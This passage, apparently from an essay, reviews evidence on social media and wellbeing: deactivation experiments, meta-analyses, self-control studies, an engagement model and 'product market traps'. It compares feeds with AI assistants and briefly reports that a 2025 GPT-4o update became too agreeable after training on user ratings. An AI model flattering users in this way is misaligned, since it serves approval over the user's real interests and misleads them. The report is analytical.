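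Both conclusions can be true, but they place the burden of proof on different sides. Ferguson wants critics to show that the product is harmful, while the Surgeon General's office wanted companies to show that it is safe. Orben thinks requiring proof of safety goes too far because it tends to ignore a technology's benefits. Requiring proof of harm has a drawback too, since a company can profit for years from a harmful product while researchers argue about study design.

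Many researchers hold positions much weaker than Ferguson's. In *Social media and youth mental health*, Sewall and Parry (2024) reject the claim that social media is the main cause of a youth mental health crisis, which still allows it to be one cause among several. In Nautilus' *Social Media Is Not Heroin*, the psychologist Michael Wadsley says that "addiction" is the wrong word for heavy use, but also that people can use social media in harmful ways. Social media may also cause harms other than reduced wellbeing. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) finds no scientific consensus overall, but describes a fairly consistent and worrying pattern in natural experiments on trust, hate crime and polarization.

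Mansfield and colleagues doubt the evidence against social media but don't treat AI as safe. They don't want researchers to ask whether "AI" harms "children", as if either were one thing, because that would repeat the mistakes of social media research. Researchers have little time, since four in five British teenagers already use generative AI.

### Features an assistant may lack

Even if social media made people unhappier, defenders of AI assistants can argue that the harm came from what accompanied the ranking formula, rather than from the formula itself: advertisers who paid for attention, friends whom users didn't want to leave, and a stream of other people's best moments.

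Some experiments suggest that comparison with peers matters. Walsh and colleagues recount one in which 1,095 Danes either quit Facebook for a week or kept using it. Quitting helped most among people who used Facebook heavily, felt envy there or mainly scrolled without posting. Walsh and colleagues also describe an Israeli company that banned Facebook at work and later relaxed the ban for some employees. Those who used it compared themselves with others more and were less happy, but only if they were young and believed that other people were having a better time. An AI assistant doesn't show people their friends' posts, so it should cause much less of this kind of unhappiness.

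Somebody who quits a social network alone leaves people behind and may miss invitations, so a whole group can stay on an app that most of its members would rather abandon. By contrast, a user who dislikes one assistant can switch to another, losing some saved conversations. Easy switching pushes companies to satisfy their users, though it could also push them towards flattery if users enjoy it.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) argues that the company's interests match its users' because people who get real help will keep paying for a subscription. The company writes that it cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that "less time in the product is a sign it worked", and that ChatGPT can now book a doctor's appointment while the user does something else. Harris praised Google search for much the same quality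 in 2013.

OpenAI has an interest in saying this, and parts of the post weaken its case. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness. But social media companies track return visits too, and compulsive users also return. OpenAI has since put advertisements in ChatGPT. Users can pay for an assistant, but a company need not rely on their payments alone.

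The remaining difference is that users tell an assistant what they want. For some requests, such as one for a spreadsheet formula, both the user and the developer can then check the result.

Some researchers want feeds to serve people's values better too. As its title indicates, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) treats values as something designers can build into a recommender. If the computer scientist Jonathan Stray and his coauthors are right, companies chose to maximize engagement and could choose differently for both feeds and assistants. The paper is about recommenders, however, so applying its view to assistants takes a further step.

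Many requests have no result that anyone can check. A person who asks whether to leave a partner, for example, can't test the answer as they could test a formula. OpenAI's post says ChatGPT should help such a person think the decision through instead of making it for them. But in training, developers may still reward the answers that people like.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a problem for defenders of these views. ChatGPT then had no advertisements, network of friends or peers to envy, and the added reward signal came from ratings that users gave deliberately. The model still became too agreeable, so approval optimization can go wrong without the features that supposedly made feeds harmful. The episode doesn't show that users' wellbeing suffered, and defenders can fairly point out that OpenAI withdrew the update and changed how it used feedback.

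### The points in dispute

The critics, the skeptics and the defenders of assistants disagree about six things:

1. What leaving does. Critics expect people who quit social media to feel better. Skeptics expect little change beyond what expectation could produce. Defenders of assistants can live with either result.
2. What use reveals. Skeptics see years of voluntary use as a sign that people benefit. Critics see habit, or friends who are hard to leave behind.
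3. Whether adolescents differ. A tiny average effect on adults is compatible with serious harm to teenagers, the group that worries Haidt and Rausch most.
4. Whether the objective or the medium is at fault. Critics blame the pursuit of engagement, while defenders of assistants blame advertising, networks and envy.
5. Whether assistants show the same pattern. Researchers can test whether training on ratings produces flattery, and whether flattery leaves people worse off, without settling anything about feeds.
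6. What capability changes. Russell expects a more capable system to do more damage with a flawed objective. Defenders can hope that it will understand better what people want and complete more work that they can check.

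## What happens when people stop using social media

Deactivation experiments directly test whether people feel better when they quit social media. Researchers pay a random group of users to deactivate their accounts, then compare them with users who keep theirs or deactivate them for less time. The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow helped run two of the largest of these experiments, before the American elections of 2018 and 2020. In both, people who stayed off Facebook felt slightly better on average than the comparison group.

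### Four weeks without Facebook

For the 2018 experiment, Allcott and colleagues advertised on Facebook for a study of "internet browsing". The advertisement didn't mention quitting, so it had no special appeal for people who already wanted to quit. Of those who signed up, 2,743 went on to name the smallest payment for which they would deactivate Facebook for four weeks, which economists call their willingness to accept.

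People naming a price have a reason to exaggerate, so the researchers used a procedure that rewards honesty. Each participant stated the minimum payment they would accept to quit before learning what a computer had offered. Anyone whose minimum was below the offer received the full offer and had to quit. Suppose a participant would quit for $60 but claimed to need $90. If the offer was $102, they would receive $102 either way, but if it was $75, they would miss out on a deal worth taking.

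The researchers offered about a third of the participants $102 to quit Facebook and nearly all the rest $0. They then compared only people who had asked for less than $102, since chance alone decided which of them were paid to quit. This group had 1,661 members (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2025, *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*). Regular checks of profile pages confirmed that more than 90% of those paid to quit stayed off Facebook.

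Quitting freed about 60 minutes a day. Participants reported spending more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone. Their wellbeing index rose by 0.09 SD, with improvements of 0.12 SD in life satisfaction, 0.10 SD in anxiety, 0.09 SD in depression and 0.08 SD in happiness. The improvement in happiness was 0.12 points on a seven-point scale.

The researchers also sent participants daily text messages asking how they felt at that moment. The feelings they reported improved by only 0.01 to 0.06 SD, which could have been chance. The evidence of improvement is therefore stronger in how people judged the month afterward than in how they felt during it.

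Heavy Facebook users in the same sample were less happy than light users. The difference suggested that quitting would have a benefit of about 0.23 SD, but the experiment found less than half of that. Unhappy people may use Facebook more, which would inflate the correlation. The correlation might also include harm that takes longer than four weeks to undo, but the text messages showed no sign that the benefit grew from week to week. Allcott told the American Economic Association that he was surprised to find any detectable effect on happiness.

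Individual experiences varied widely around the average. One participant felt "way less stressed", while another felt "very cut off from people that I like". Quitting helped people more if they had started out less happy or had less of a social life offline. People who mostly scrolled benefited no more than people who posted and commented, although in the Danish experiment that Walsh and colleagues recounted, the scrollers gained more.

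Quitting also left participants less informed about the news. They spent eight fewer minutes a day on it, and an index of their news knowledge fell by 0.19 SD, which meant an average score of about 7.1 instead of 7.3 on a ten-question quiz. Their political views became less polarized, by 0.16 SD on another index.

About 80% of those who quit for four weeks said deactivation had been good for them. That figure should be discounted somewhat, because people in the control group, who had deactivated for only 24 hours, also tended to say it had been good for them.

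People's later behavior is more convincing. One week after the four-week period ended, 11% of the people who had been paid to quit still had their accounts deactivated, compared with 3% of the control group. After nine weeks, the figures were 5% and 2.5%. Those who returned reported using the Facebook app 12 fewer minutes a day than the control group. But among iPhone users who read their usage time off their phones, the reduction was less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

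### Why the survey and the price disagree

Although the survey answers suggest that people are better off without Facebook, participants seem to value it highly, judging by the prices they set for giving it up. After the researchers weighted the sample to resemble American Facebook users, the median price for four weeks away was $100 and the mean was $180. Almost one participant in five wanted more than $500. If each price measures what a user gains, 172 million American users gained about $31 billion from four weeks of Facebook.

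The findings conflict partly because a price reflects everything a person cares about, while the survey mainly measured mood and life satisfaction. Participants missed posting about family birthdays and taking part in online groups. People also pay to follow football teams that usually make them unhappy, and few would call this a mistake.

But some people may have asked for too much money because they misjudged what life without Facebook would be like. To test this, the researchers asked everyone how much they would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for a second four weeks, once before the first four weeks began and again when they ended. Compared with the control group, people who had quit lowered their price by up to 14%. So they learned something from quitting, but they still wanted most of the money. Critics can reply that four weeks may be too short to break a habit, and that each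 participant's friends were still on Facebook.

The prices are also unstable. After learning that they would receive $102 for the first four weeks, participants asked for much more to give up the next four. Some wrote that eight weeks away would be harder to arrange, but the researchers concluded that the $102 had also influenced what people asked for. People tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Allcott and colleagues cite a survey by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in which the median respondent would pay $1 a month for Facebook but want $59 a month to stop using it.

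Finally, the two results describe partly different people. The $180 average includes people who wanted hundreds of dollars to quit Facebook, but the 0.09 SD gain comes only from people who would quit for less than $102. If the people who valued Facebook most would have gained least from leaving, 0.09 SD overstates the benefit for users as a whole. The researchers found little sign of this when they compared participants who had asked for more money with those who had asked for less, but they could not test it among people who had asked for more than $102.

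Allcott and colleagues concluded that Facebook has large benefits for its users and real downsides. The survey is better evidence of whether Facebook makes users less happy than the price they put on it, because people can want to keep a product for reasons other than happiness. But that price is a reason not to treat a small loss of happiness as proof that users would be better off without Facebook.

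### Six weeks before the 2020 election

The second experiment was about twenty times larger because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, helped run it. The company placed invitations at the top of users' feeds, switched off participants' accounts and recorded who logged back in. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

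*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had agreed to deactivate for $25 a week. The researchers randomly offered 27% of them $150 to stay off for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The experiment therefore measured the effect of five additional weeks away. Because the control group also took a break, its members also thought of themselves as taking part in a deactivation study, which should have reduced the difference in what the two groups expected.

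News outlets have misreported this design. NDTV's headline, *36,000 People Quit Social Media For Six Weeks. Here's What Researchers Found*, is wrong because the researchers asked only about 9,600 people to stay off for six weeks and nearly 26,000 to stay off for one. Each person also gave up just one platform, and 15 to 20% of people in the six-week groups still used it on a given day.

At the end, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. An index of the three answers improved by 0.060 SD among people who left Facebook and 0.041 SD among people who left Instagram. The average change across both platforms and all three questions was equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

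The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the Instagram result is less certain. On its own, the Instagram result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.016). But the researchers tested 61 main outcomes, most of them political, and about three would pass at that level even if quitting changed nothing. After they corrected for this, the Instagram result no longer met the threshold they had set in advance. They note that readers interested only in emotional state may reasonably prefer the uncorrected p-value.

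Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD from leaving Instagram, nearly three times the average for all its users. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, and they divided the participants in several ways, which makes a large effect more likely to appear by chance. The differences among the four groups defined by age and sex narrowly missed statistical significance. People over 35 gained more from leaving Facebook than younger adults did, so the experiment does not suggest that younger users suffer more in general. All participants were adults, and adolescents have been studied in separate trials.

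The benefit of leaving did not differ significantly between heavier and lighter users of either platform. Heavier users would be expected to gain more if time on the app caused the harm. The benefit also did not differ significantly between people who were more and less involved in politics, which is some evidence that it was not simply relief from election news.

A review of 419 trials of psychological interventions meant to improve wellbeing, including mindfulness and cognitive behavioral therapy, implies an average benefit of 0.27 SD. Leaving Facebook produced about 22% of that benefit and leaving Instagram about 15%. The working paper swaps these two percentages. The Facebook effect is large for something as simple as deactivating an account, but it is far smaller than one would expect if Facebook were the main cause of its users' unhappiness.

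### Where the time went

About a quarter of the participants let the researchers track which apps they used. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app but only 9 fewer minutes on apps overall, so other apps took up about three-quarters of the time they had freed. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day there, and their total time on apps did not measurably change. Both groups spent a few more minutes a day on each of Twitter, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and web browsers.

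In 2018, participants reported spending more time offline and less on other social media. They may have misjudged their habits, since they only rated each activity on a scale from "a lot less" to "a lot more" than usual. The 2020 records are better evidence of how people spent their time, although they cover only participants who agreed to tracking.

These substitutions affect how to interpret the 0.060 and 0.041 SD estimates. A person who replaces Instagram with TikTok and YouTube is still using feeds tuned to engagement, so their experience tells us little about life without such feeds. If all these apps were equally harmful, switching from Instagram to the others would produce no benefit, however great the harm. Allcott and Gentzkow acknowledge that restricting more apps at once could have had larger effects.

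The experiments therefore give a fair estimate of what an adult can expect from leaving one platform, but a poor one of how much harm all the platforms do together. The participants were also unusual. Fewer than 1% of those invited completed the study, and all of them were willing to give up the platform for $25 a week. Allcott and Gentzkow write that their coauthors disagree about how far the findings apply elsewhere.

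### Asking people to cut down

Other researchers have asked people to use social media less without closing their accounts. In a 2018 study, the psychologist Melissa Hunt and her colleagues asked students at the University of Pennsylvania to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes a day each. The students became less lonely, and those who started with high levels of depression became less depressed. Most other measures did not change.

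The Association for Psychological Science reported that a team led from Carleton University in Canada tried to reproduce these benefits in four studies and failed. In the first three, few of the 644 participants kept to 30 minutes a day. The participants were all iPhone users under 30 who had been spending nearly three hours a day on social media. The researchers also tried restricting people to contacts they knew offline and limiting the apps that participants thought affected them most, but neither change helped.

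The fourth study, of 229 people, raised the daily limit to an hour and added daily reminders. More than half of the people given a limit never met it on any of the 21 days, and only two met it every day. As a group, they did not use social media significantly less than the control group. This is a good reason to doubt advice that only sets a time limit. By contrast, when people were paid to deactivate an account in 2018, more than 90% complied.

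*Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (JAMA Network Open, 2025) reports the most encouraging recent result. Of 373 young adults offered the choice of taking a week off five social media platforms, 295 accepted. Their depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.0 points, or about a quarter. Loneliness did not change significantly.

The study had no control group, so researchers can't separate the effect of the break from the recovery of people who happened to enroll during a bad month. According to Newser's *Brief Social Media 'Detox' Can Improve Mental Health*, participants also received $150 and found Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat harder to give up than Facebook and X.

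### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta scientists and the survey firm Nielsen also studied quitting, in work known internally as Project Mercury. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports how lawyers for American school districts described the study in a lawsuit against Meta and other platforms. According to internal documents the lawyers quote, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

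The lawyers allege that Meta then abandoned the research and dismissed the results internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee reportedly insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another reportedly worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The lawyers also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

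Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed and that the lawsuit relies on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". The underlying documents were not public when these reports appeared, and Meta had asked the court to strike them.

The reported finding is plausible, since it agrees in direction with both deactivation experiments. But without the size of the effect, the number of participants or details of the control group, nobody outside Meta can tell whether it is evidence of more harm than those experiments found. Participants' expectations might also have produced the result, as Meta objected, but that would have been a reason to run a better study. That same year, Meta was helping to run the election experiment, and it had no power to suppress those results.

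The allegation is more useful as evidence about the company than about Facebook's effects. If firms can quietly drop studies with unwelcome results, the published research will make their products look safer than they are. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* later reported that, according to further unredacted documents, Meta rebuffed other internal efforts to study its effects on teenagers' health.

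### Why the reviews disagree

Researchers have run dozens of small trials in which people quit social media or use it less. Meta-analyses of these trials have produced estimates ranging from no effect to a benefit several times larger than the one in the 2020 experiment.

Ferguson's review found almost no effect. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, found a small benefit to wellbeing, which they considered only weak support for restricting use. Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* gives the size of that benefit as 0.17. May, Malouff and Meynadier (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, found a larger effect on depression. A 2026 preprint, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, reports benefits on most of its measures. The effects in the table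 are in units close to standard deviations.

| Review | What it pooled | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 experiments | 0.09, not distinguishable from zero |
| Lemahieu's team, described by PsyPost | 10 experiments on complete abstinence in adults | No significant effect on emotions or life satisfaction |
| Burnell and colleagues | Randomized trials of restriction | 0.17 for wellbeing |
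| May and colleagues | 10 randomized trials, 1,491 people | 0.25 for depression |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 studies, 7,160 people | 0.22 for depression, 0.19 for anxiety, 0.36 for wellbeing |

The reviews disagree partly because they pooled different trials. May and colleagues included trials in which people cut down on social media without quitting, and Lemahieu and colleagues left these out. Cutting down may work better than quitting if people give up their most wasteful hour of use each day but still get messages from friends. The reviews also measured different outcomes. A break could relieve symptoms of depression without making people more satisfied with their lives, although the preprint's largest effect was on wellbeing.

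The length of the break may also matter. Thrul and colleagues criticized Ferguson for not examining whether longer breaks helped more, and the preprint found that they did for depression. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the preprint's trials lasted one to three weeks, and their average benefit exceeds what Allcott and his coauthors found after four weeks in 2018 and five additional weeks in 2020.

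Small trials probably account for much of the rest. Allcott and colleagues gathered seven earlier experiments that lasted at least a week, and the estimates ranged from 0.02 SD in a trial of 151 people to 0.47 SD in a trial of 140. Trials that small will often show a large effect or none by chance, and researchers and journals are more likely to publish large effects. May and colleagues corrected for this and still found a benefit of 0.25, but such corrections rely on guesses about unpublished results.

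The seven earlier trials averaged 0.11 SD when weighted by precision. The 2020 Facebook estimate was about 4.6 times as precise as the estimate from a typical earlier trial. Under the simplest pooling method, a study's weight grows with the square of its precision, so the 2020 experiment would count about as much as 21 typical trials. Many meta-analyses weight studies more equally, on the assumption that the true effect differs from trial to trial. That is reasonable when trials differ as much as these do, but it gives small studies more influence on the average.

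The 2020 experiment can't be part of any review with a known number of participants, because 31,282 people completed it and the largest of those reviews covers 7,160. The best estimate for an adult leaving one platform is therefore between about 0.04 and 0.1 SD. A student who cuts down on every platform at once might gain more, but the evidence comes mainly from small trials.

The preprint also estimates that a short-term worldwide reduction in social media use could plausibly ease 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. This estimate applies results from mostly college-aged volunteers to all social media users. The trials are too short and too narrow to support such a precise global figure.

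### Results from other countries

During the 2022 French presidential election, researchers compared 1,117 people who deactivated Facebook with 1,129 who did not. According to Scimex's *Deleting your Facebook may increase your well-being but reduce your political knowledge*, those who left had slightly higher wellbeing and knew less about politics, as in the United States in 2018. Leaving did not reduce polarization in France, though it had in the United States.

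Quitting could have different effects outside rich democracies like France and the United States, in places where people depend on social media for uncensored news or contact with relatives abroad. To test this, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, planned to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries reduce their use for two weeks, and to continue collecting data throughout 2026. Nature agreed in principle to publish the paper before the researchers had the main results, so a null finding should still be published. The researchers have withheld the results of their pilots in three countries so that other people can predict the outcome first.

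### What one person's short break cannot measure

Skeptics often argue that if social media had caused a large decline in mental health, quitting would bring a large improvement. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, replies that this does not follow, because randomized trials measure what happens when one person quits for a few weeks, while critics of social media are concerned with what happened when almost a whole generation joined for years.

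Quitting social media may not undo the effects of joining. Felton gives the example of a girl who starts using it young and learns to compare herself constantly with classmates and influencers. After two years of use, three weeks off the apps might do little to change that habit. A trial of people like her would then find almost no benefit from quitting, even if joining had done them considerable harm. A better test would compare people who had used social media for years with similar people who had never started.

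Felton also distinguishes the effect of one person leaving from the effect of everybody leaving:

effect of leaving alone = (symptoms if only this person quits) − (symptoms if nobody quits)

effect of everybody leaving = (symptoms if everybody quits) − (symptoms if nobody quits)

Suppose a student's own social media use adds one point to her depression score and her classmates' use adds three. If she quits by herself, her score falls by one point, but if the whole school quits, it falls by four. A trial in which only she quit would miss three-quarters of the harm. Her classmates' use might affect her because they show posts to her on their own phones, because their low mood spreads to her, or because they socialize online without her. News outlets might also publish more negative stories because people share them more, and she would still read those stories after quitting.

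These effects can also work in the opposite direction. A long break might lose its benefit as people get used to it, and widespread use of social media might push companies to remove harmful content. Felton uses the argument to answer one objection and does not claim to show that social media caused the decline. Because of the same limits, critics cannot cite the trials as evidence of a large harm to society. They would need studies of whole schools or communities, which are harder to run because people in one school can influence people in another and many people will not comply.

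Leaving a platform removes everything on it, including friends' posts, advertisements, notifications and the ranking of the feed. The harm from engagement optimization could therefore account for all, part or none of the 0.060 SD benefit.

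## Whether people's use shows that they benefit

People who spend hours a day on social media, and who want a lot of money to leave it, seem to benefit from it. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, because it treats people's choices as evidence of what they want. Skeptics rely on it when they point out that billions of users could leave and don't, and companies rely on it when they treat time spent as a sign of value.

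People's use of an app does not show that they benefit from it if they use it for longer than they would have chosen in advance. It also does not show this if they would rather nobody used the app, and use it only because being the only one off it would be worse. Researchers have tested both possibilities with money at stake.

### Paying people to cut down and letting them set limits

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) measured how much of people's social media use they would not have chosen beforehand. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed software that recorded which app was open on their Android phones. They spent 153 minutes a day on the apps studied, which were Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Browsers took up 44 of those minutes, so what the paper calls social media includes a good deal of ordinary web use.

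The paper defines addiction as habit combined with poor self-control. Habit means that using an app today makes a person want it more later. Poor self-control means using it more today than one would have chosen yesterday. Habit alone needn't be bad, since a person who keeps up with friends this month may have more to talk about with them next month.

To measure habit, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the first three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. Without habit, their use should have returned to normal at once.

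Participants knew about the payments three weeks ahead and correctly predicted that the effect would outlast the payments. Someone acting on that knowledge would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. But participants' early reduction was only about 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for someone who takes full account of habit.

To measure self-control, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting their own daily limit on each app. Changes took effect the next day, and most people who reached a limit could not override it immediately. Someone who always sticks to their plans has no use for such a tool, but 78% of those who had it kept limits tight enough to matter until the final weeks, without being paid to. Having the tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to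 keep it for three weeks.

Allcott and colleagues combined the two results to estimate the strength of temptation in dollars. Paying people $2.50 an hour had cut use by 56 minutes a day, and the limits cut it by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. If use falls in proportion to the payment, paying about $1.09 an hour would have the same effect as the limits. So people acted in the moment as if an hour on these apps was worth about $1.09 more than they had thought beforehand.

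Removing this temptation would cut use by 24 minutes a day at first, and the reduction would roughly double as the habit weakened. The researchers estimate that an extra minute of use a day in one three-week period leads to 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next period, 0.10 in the one after and less after that, for a total of about 0.49. Those extra minutes also strengthen the habit, so the long-run effect is 1/(1 − 0.49), or about 1.96, times the immediate one. The long-run reduction is therefore 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use.

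The 31% is a projection, and the experiment does not fully support it. If habits fade as people cut down, the limits should have saved more time as the weeks passed. Instead, the saving fell from 24 minutes to 19, perhaps because people lost motivation. I put more weight on the 16% that the researchers measured directly, though it may be too low because many people overrode their limits.

Participants were younger and more often female than American adults in general, but weighting the data to correct for this raised the estimate, so the makeup of the sample does not account for the result. Only 5% of participants had been using an app to limit their phone use before the study, which is harder to explain. The surveys walked people through setting limits, which probably led more of them to do so, and the tools built into most phones are easy to override. Perhaps the wasted time also doesn't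 bother people enough for them to look for a remedy.

The estimated loss is small for each person, about 22 cents a day, because the 24 minutes a day that poor self-control adds are still worth something to users, though less than they seem at the time. In a policy brief of the same name, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the total at $20.3 billion a year for all American users. They compare this with estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. On these figures, people would gain from using social media somewhat less but would lose far more by quitting. The effect of poor self-control also varied widely, adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

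### When longer sessions are worth less

A company that records only how long people use an app can't tell whether that time was well spent or wasted. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows why with a model in which each user makes decisions with two systems. The impulsive system reacts to whatever is on the screen, while the reflective system thinks ahead. The model treats the reflective system's preferences as what the user really wants. If an item appeals to the impulsive system, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective system decides whether to continue.

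The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item while the reflective system is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective system wants another.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive system, which the paper calls "moreishness".

Each session begins with items the user wants, 1/(1 − q) of them on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. The user may then keep scrolling on impulse for another p/(1 − p) items. These bring no value and use up time worth W each. Therefore:

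items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective system never opens the app. Suppose v is 3 and W is 1, and a company tries several versions of its feed.

| Feed | q | p | Items seen | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.857 | 11 | 4 |
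| Still more tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Too tempting | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The more interesting feed and the more tempting one both raise the session from 6 items to 11. An A/B test of session length would score them equally, although the more interesting feed doubles the value of a session and the more tempting one cuts it by more than half. If the company keeps making the feed more tempting, sessions grow longer until p reaches about 0.91. At that point a visit is worth nothing, and any further increase makes the user quit. The company sees a very engaged user leave suddenly for no visible reason.

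Some content is both tempting and valuable, so making a feed more tempting can help users up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues compare platforms to a party host who refills whichever bowl is empty, which works well for salad and badly for potato chips. They prove that maximizing engagement can fail users in only two ways. The most engaging content may be more tempting than the content that would serve them best, or it may hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If little of the content is tempting and the items are about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing value.

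The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it infers what they want from what they do. Giving up advertising therefore would not solve the problem. Asking users how long they had meant to stay would help.

The model contains no data, so it can't be used to estimate how much of a real feed is chips. It also assumes that the reflective system knows how long sessions tend to run, which means that anyone who keeps opening the app must gain from it on average. Real people predict their use fairly well. Participants in the phone experiment underestimated their future use by only 6 minutes a day, or about 4%. Poor self-control can therefore explain why people get less from an app than they could, but it does not easily explain how most users could be worse off than if the app didn't exist.

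### Paying for everybody to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, define a product market trap as a situation in which a person chooses to use a product but would be better off if nobody used it. This can happen even to people with good self-control when other people's use makes life worse for anyone who stays off a platform, for example because friends share their news and plans there.

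The usual way of valuing an app can't detect such a trap. It asks what a person would accept to leave while everybody else stays, so a high price could mean that the app is good or that being left out is bad. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore asked more than 1,000 American college students about leaving together as well as leaving alone. Each student made a series of choices that narrowed their price for four weeks to a range of $20:

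1. Users first chose between keeping their account and leaving for various sums, while everybody else at their university stayed.
2. They made the same choice again, supposing that the researchers had also offered all the other participating students money to leave.
3. They then chose for all the participating students, including themselves. Anyone who wanted everybody to leave was offered money to keep things as they were, and the amount they turned down showed how much they would pay for everybody to leave.

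*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave the platform by themselves and $39 to leave when others had been asked to. But they would have paid an average of $24 for the whole campus to leave, and the average rose to $43 when students who didn't use TikTok were included. Instagram users wanted $47 to leave by themselves and $37 to leave when others had been asked to. They would have paid $6 for the whole campus to leave, or $9 when non-users were included.

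If we count a campus without TikTok as zero, the averages imply these values for a typical user:

| | Everybody else stays | Everybody else leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **The user stays** | −$24 | $39 |
| **The user leaves** | −$79 | $0 |

The −$79 is the −$24 value of being on TikTok with everybody else, minus the $55 that a user would need to be paid to leave while the others stayed. Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid an average of $65 for the others to leave, which is reasonably close to $79.

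This is a prisoner's dilemma. Staying is better for each student whatever the others do, by $55 if they stay and by $39 if they leave. Yet everybody is worse off when all stay than when all leave. An agreement to quit would be hard to keep, because each student would want to return once the others had gone. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students might enjoy being among the few on campus who still had access.

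A trap gives companies a reason to make staying off a platform less pleasant. TikTok, for example, doesn't show comments to people without an account. But a trap doesn't depend on how a feed ranks posts, so a platform with a chronological feed could create one if enough of a person's friends used it.

### How far to trust the students' answers

The campus-wide departure never took place. The researchers had told students that it would go ahead if two-thirds of their university signed up, but the company that recruited participants had, on average, only 7% of undergraduates at these colleges registered with it. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their wording came close to deception. Students asked about Instagram gave a mass departure a 45% chance on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value the platform more highly. Still, only one student at each university would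 have decided for everybody, so hardly anyone had much money at stake.

The researchers asked other students the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps. These students wanted payment even if everybody left, and only 5% preferred a world without the apps. So participants weren't simply agreeing to ban whatever the survey mentioned. But they did value the apps less when the question was about everybody leaving, so some of the fall in value for TikTok and Instagram may reflect a dislike of phones or large technology companies rather than a fear of being left out. The fall was significantly larger for Instagram than for navigation apps, which suggests that such dislike explains only part of it.

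The estimated share of users who are trapped depends heavily on how the question is asked. Only 46% of Instagram users would have had everybody leave, compared with 60% of TikTok users, so on this measure the evidence for a trap is weaker for Instagram. But when the researchers asked directly, 57% of Instagram users and 33% of TikTok users preferred a world without the platform. Perhaps many TikTok users liked the idea of a month's break together but didn't want to lose the app for good.

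The participants had also chosen to take part in a study about leaving the platforms. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to join. Among Instagram users who declined, 39% preferred a world without Instagram. Combining them with those who agreed brings the share who preferred such a world to about 47%. The $43 average for TikTok is also skewed, because people who didn't use TikTok made up nearly half of the final sample but only about a third of the students who began the survey. Restoring the original proportions would lower the average to about $38.

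Students may be especially prone to such traps because they live among their friends and care a lot about being included. The researchers expect some effect in other groups but don't claim to know its size. Some of them have since founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, so they have a financial interest in the idea.

The study's evidence on why people stay is mixed. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok said they stayed for fear of missing out. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction. But when asked how they would feel if they alone left, about a third of each group said they wouldn't much mind.

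### The price after a month away

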